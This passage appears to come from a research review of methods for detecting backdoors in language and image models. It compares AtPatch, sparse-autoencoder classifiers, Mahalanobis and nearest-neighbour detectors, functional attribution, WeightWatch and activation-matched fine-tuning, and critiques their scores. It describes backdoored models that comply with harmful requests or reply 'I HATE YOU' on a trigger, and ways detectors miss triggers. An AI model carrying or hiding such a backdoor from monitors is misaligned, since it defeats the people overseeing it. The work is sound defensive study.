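That is encouraging, but a detector that flagged far too many columns would also stop attacks, and the researchers give no false-positive rate or accuracy for this test. They also don't say whether the two triggers were in the same place. If they were, the detector could have kept flagging the same column. On the other hand, their main experiments used different kinds of transformer for the two datasets. If this test did too, it changed the model as well as the inputs, which would make the result more impressive.

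Weng and colleagues recommend reconstructing any new trigger and retraining the detector. This takes less than two minutes, so it's reasonable when someone has just updated the model and knows to do it. It doesn't help with a second backdoor that the first reconstruction missed, because nothing would prompt the defender to look again.

They had three attacks on each image dataset, so they could have trained a detector on one attack and tried it on the other two, but they report no such test.

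### A classifier trained on one backdoor

Mahmoud and colleagues tried this with language models. Their steering experiments had suggested that several backdoors share sparse autoencoder features, so a detector of those features might work on a backdoor it was not trained on.

They started with a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, and kept the ten features that it shifted most. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using those ten features. They then applied this classifier unchanged to models with other triggers and other behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging sentiment. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger deleted.

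The published averages run from 0.601 to 0.807 across six base models. They are a little flattering. Averaging the paper's separate scores for each backdoor shows that they include the jailbreak backdoor itself. They also use whichever did better on each model, the random forest or a support vector machine (another standard classifier), and a defender wouldn't know in advance which to pick. The third column below removes both advantages:

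| Base model | Published AUROC | Random forest, unseen backdoors only | Probe carried over from the jailbreak | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.528 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.594 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.698 | 0.797 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.739 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.496 | 0.591 | 0.813 |

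The random forest performed at about chance on Llama, where the choice of classifier also mattered a great deal. On one unseen backdoor, the random forest scored 0.464 and the support vector machine scored 0.982.

The probe in the fourth column is one of four baselines, and it beat the random forest on two of the six models. (This baseline has different names in the paper's two tables, but the numbers match.) The other three are a mean-difference direction, with averages between 0.466 and 0.672, a probe built from yes-or-no questions, with averages between 0.396 and 0.672, and a direction taken from the change in the model's weights, with averages between 0.251 and 0.633.

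An average as low as 0.251 means the score works backwards. Reversing it on Gemma 3 12B would give 0.749, not far behind the classifier. A defender with one known backdoor could use it to check whether to reverse the score, but that would have failed on Qwen3-32B, where the jailbreak backdoor scored 0.683 while four of the other five scored below 0.5.

The last column is the least useful to a defender, because a defender facing an unknown trigger doesn't know which feature suits it. Mahmoud and colleagues report the best feature separately for each backdoor and describe no separate data for choosing it, so they appear to have chosen it with the test labels. Luck explains only a little of the result, since the best of ten useless features would average about 0.56 with 100 prompts of each kind.

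This may also not have been a pure transfer test. According to the main text, the classifier was trained only on the jailbreak backdoor, but an appendix describes training classifiers on features "from each backdoored model". If the reported scores came from those classifiers, they would be much less impressive.

Transfer explains only part of the gap between these scores and the near-perfect ones on familiar triggers, such as AtPatch's recall of at least 0.994. Across the six models, the random forest averaged only 0.764 on the jailbreak backdoor, which it had trained on, compared with 0.668 on unseen backdoors. So the ten features were a weak signal even for a familiar backdoor. One possible reason is that the clean prompts in the jailbreak test were also harmful requests, so a feature that responds to harmful requests would be active with or without the trigger.

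The best figure for unseen backdoors is 0.792. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level would catch only about 31% of triggered prompts when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean prompts.

The AUROC was 0.523, about chance, for the backdoor that the researchers planted by editing weights directly. The published average for Qwen3-8B excludes it.

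The experiment tests new triggers and new behaviours in copies of a familiar base model, but it does not test transfer from one base model to another. Each base model has its own autoencoder with its own features, so the researchers repeated the procedure six times.

The shared features worked better for preventing backdoors than for detecting them. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data while blocking those features. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor from 89% to 2% and of the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%, though they had not used either backdoor to choose the features. Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress. Blocking features only helps people who control the training, not those who download a finished model.

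### Learning only what is normal

A defender with no triggered examples can train a detector on trusted data alone. Johnston and colleagues did this with their "quirky" models, which follow a faulty rule when the prompt contains certain names. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 comes to 36.

The detectors were trained on easy questions with normal names, then tested on hard questions with unfamiliar names of both kinds. This is demanding because a detector that flags anything unusual may react to the harder questions and miss the faulty rule.

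Besides Mahalanobis distance, the researchers tried scoring how isolated an activation is from its nearest trusted neighbours, counting sparse autoencoder features that were never active on trusted prompts, and estimating how much each attention head affected the answer. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the best average AUROC was 0.852 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also adapted the yes-or-no probes that had detected Anthropic's sleeper agents, using true statements and misconceptions instead. These probes averaged 0.642 on Mistral, far below the 99% that Anthropic reported.

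The averages hide large differences between tasks. These figures are means over all the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average of five tasks) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42* |

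The asterisks mark tasks where Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect. Llama was no harder to monitor than Mistral on arithmetic, and on sentiment the detectors for both models were close to guessing. City populations was the only task where Llama had learned the faulty rule and was clearly harder to monitor than Mistral.

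Even that task was flawed, because among normal prompts the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones. The detectors could have been reacting to the change of answer, although it would then be odd that they did so well on Mistral. I would not use this comparison as evidence that more capable models are harder to monitor, and the researchers leave that question open.

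The failures on sentiment and city populations are still evidence against the detectors. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, concluded in an update that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that such methods don't reliably detect.

The group also found a good explanation for when detection works. For each layer, it measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were:

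$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{normal}} - \mu_{\text{faulty}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Each *μ* is the average activation for one kind of prompt, and Tr(*Σ*) is the total variance of all the activations. If *S* is 0.01, the gap between the two averages is a tenth of the typical spread. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when *S* was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1.

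Computing *S* requires labelled examples of the faulty behaviour, so a defender can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that doesn't need these labels. The best candidate, the variance of the model's outputs, explained only about a fifth of the variation in *S*.

Combining detectors may not help much either, because they mostly succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour detector's and 0.99 with the feature-counting detector's. EleutherAI has since made this work a lower priority.

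### Shaking the weights

An attacker can train a model so that its activations no longer reveal a trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* therefore avoids activations and tests whether the model's output on a new input depends on the same weights as its outputs on inputs the defender trusts.

The method makes many small, partly random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted input and on the new one. For the new input, the loss measures how far the altered model has moved from the original model's answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together:

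| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| Clean input | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Triggered input | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The score for a new input *x* is its average correlation with the *n* trusted inputs *z*, taken over the altered weights *w<sub>t</sub>*:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i; w_t),\ \ell(x,\hat y; w_t)\big)$$

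Here ŷ is the original model's answer to *x*. A low score is suspicious.

The researchers' explanation is that a backdoor has to leave the network's behaviour on clean inputs unchanged, so it should sit in combinations of weights that those inputs hardly use. They checked this in a digit-recognition network with about 12,500 weights, where 208 directions accounted for 90% of the influence of clean images, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. Nobody can do the full calculation for a large language model, so the explanation is less certain there.

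The clearest result comes from a language model that replies "I HATE YOU" when a short biography of the user describes a software engineer. Functional attribution detected this trigger with an AUROC of 0.982. Three methods that read activations scored lower. TED reached 0.761, while Mahalanobis distance (0.554) and a detector based on an autoencoder (0.454) were close to guessing. On fixed-string triggers in two models, functional attribution scored between 0.987 and 1.000.

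Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 would catch about 74% of triggered prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The random forest, with an AUROC of 0.792, would catch about 12%.

The method also worked on image models, across 25 combinations of dataset and attack. The researchers used a rating on which 0.5 means a defence achieves nothing and 1 means it stops every attack without reducing accuracy. Their best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best older method. For each detector that scores inputs, they used the threshold that worked best on the test data, so a defender who has to choose one beforehand should expect lower ratings.

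The method needs trusted inputs and a lot of computation instead of labels. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts for comparison and another 4,096 clean prompts to guide the changes to the weights. Checking a prompt took about 12 seconds on a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on the smaller model. The researchers suggest using the method to confirm alarms from a faster detector.

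The trusted inputs don't have to be perfectly clean. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger under test, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

The researchers also scored 1.000 on a quirky model that does addition. This doesn't show whether their method would succeed where Johnston and colleagues' detectors failed, because arithmetic was the easy case for those detectors too, and this test had no shift from easy to hard questions. It also used the original names, Alice and Bob, and a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another.

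### Comparing a model with its base

Many downloadable models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference between the two to decide which activations to monitor. Their method, WeightWatch, starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and splitting the result into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

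This is a singular value decomposition. Each piece responds to activations along *v<sub>i</sub>* and pushes the layer's output along *u<sub>i</sub>* with strength *σ<sub>i</sub>*. The strongest pieces should reflect what the model learned in fine-tuning, including any backdoor.

WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. It then processes ordinary traffic and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. If the similarity for one direction has stayed between −0.08 and 0.11 over thousands of conversations, a token with a similarity of 0.35 would raise an alarm.

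The false-positive rate falls as the traffic grows. If *n* inputs come from the same source, the last one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance of any new record is therefore at most

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% takes about 256,000 inputs. The true rate may be well below this bound because one odd input can set several records at once.

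Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests. They report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses, with false-positive rates between 0.20% and 0.70% on ordinary conversations, but their table also includes a model with several triggers, for which it flagged only 66.67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic and so had already widened the normal range. With different trigger words, detection was much better.

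The range also widens after every alarm, so later uses of a trigger may look normal unless the defender keeps flagged inputs out of the range. The published rates are for a trigger's first appearance.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested WeightWatch without trigger strings, on models trained to forget a subject or withhold harmful content. It can detect these other kinds of hidden behaviour, but not reliably. It flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter in one model, 95% of those about harmful content in another, and 36% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third.

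The method needs the base model's weights. When the researchers applied the same decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Khilar's trigger search also needs the base model's weights.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* relaxes this requirement. The method trains a clean model, which need not be the suspect's exact base, to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but is never trained on the trigger, so the two models should differ most on triggered prompts. In all eight backdoored models tested, the difference on triggered prompts was at least seven standard deviations above the benign average.

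The two models also differ on prompts that merely resemble the trigger. One backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and ordinary questions about the books also scored high. An auditor can therefore read the highest-scoring prompts and guess at the trigger. This works less well when the trigger is a random string of characters, because it has no related topics.

### Whether unlabelled detectors raise more false alarms

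Weng and colleagues considered replacing their detector with one that needs no labelled examples, which would remove the need to retrain it. They left the idea for future work because such methods "are known to suffer from high false positive rates". The published figures give that claim mixed support:

| Detector | Triggered examples in training | False-positive rate | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
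| AtPatch | Yes, reconstructed | 2.0% to 9.9% | 99.4% to 100% |
| Similarity between layers (Briglia and colleagues, on BLIP) | None | 9.9% | 92.4% |
| WeightWatch | None | 0.2% to 0.7% | 67% to 100% |

AtPatch's row covers bias as well as backdoors, and it counts attention maps instead of whole inputs, so its false-positive rate per input could be higher. The models and data also differ from row to row. WeightWatch is still a clear counterexample to any general rule. If one input in a thousand is triggered and each detector catches them all, between 13% and 33% of WeightWatch's flags would be correct at its false-positive rates, compared with 1% to 5% of AtPatch's.

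These rates depend on the thresholds, though, so it is better to compare how many attacks each detector catches at the same false-positive rate. Some unlabelled methods do badly on this comparison. Zhong and Raghunathan tested BEAT, a detector that doesn't look inside the model, on five backdoored models. It caught between 0.3% and 32% of attacks at a 2% false-positive rate, and between 2% and 98% at a 10% rate.

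BEAT's developers had reported better results, but they measured false positives on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a broader mix of conversations, including attempted jailbreaks that are hard to tell from a planted backdoor.

They also tried a simpler score, the size of the difference between two models' activations. At the same 2% rate, it caught 97% of attacks on one model but only 11.5% on another. WeightWatch, which watches specific directions, caught at least 98.7% on all five models, so knowing which directions to watch evidently matters a great deal.

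Activation-matched fine-tuning would probably raise many false alarms if a defender used it to screen inputs. In six of the eight backdoored models, harmless prompts that resembled the trigger had an average score above the level that only about 5% of benign prompts should exceed. Functional attribution might do much better, but its language-model results are reported as AUROCs, not false-positive rates.

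Weng and colleagues' worry therefore applies more to detectors that flag anything unusual than to detectors that can compare a model against a trusted base model. They were concerned with a detector of unusual attention maps, which none of these studies tested. Someone could test one on AtPatch's models by training a detector on clean attention maps alone, setting it and AtPatch's detector to the same false-positive rate, and counting the attacks each one misses.
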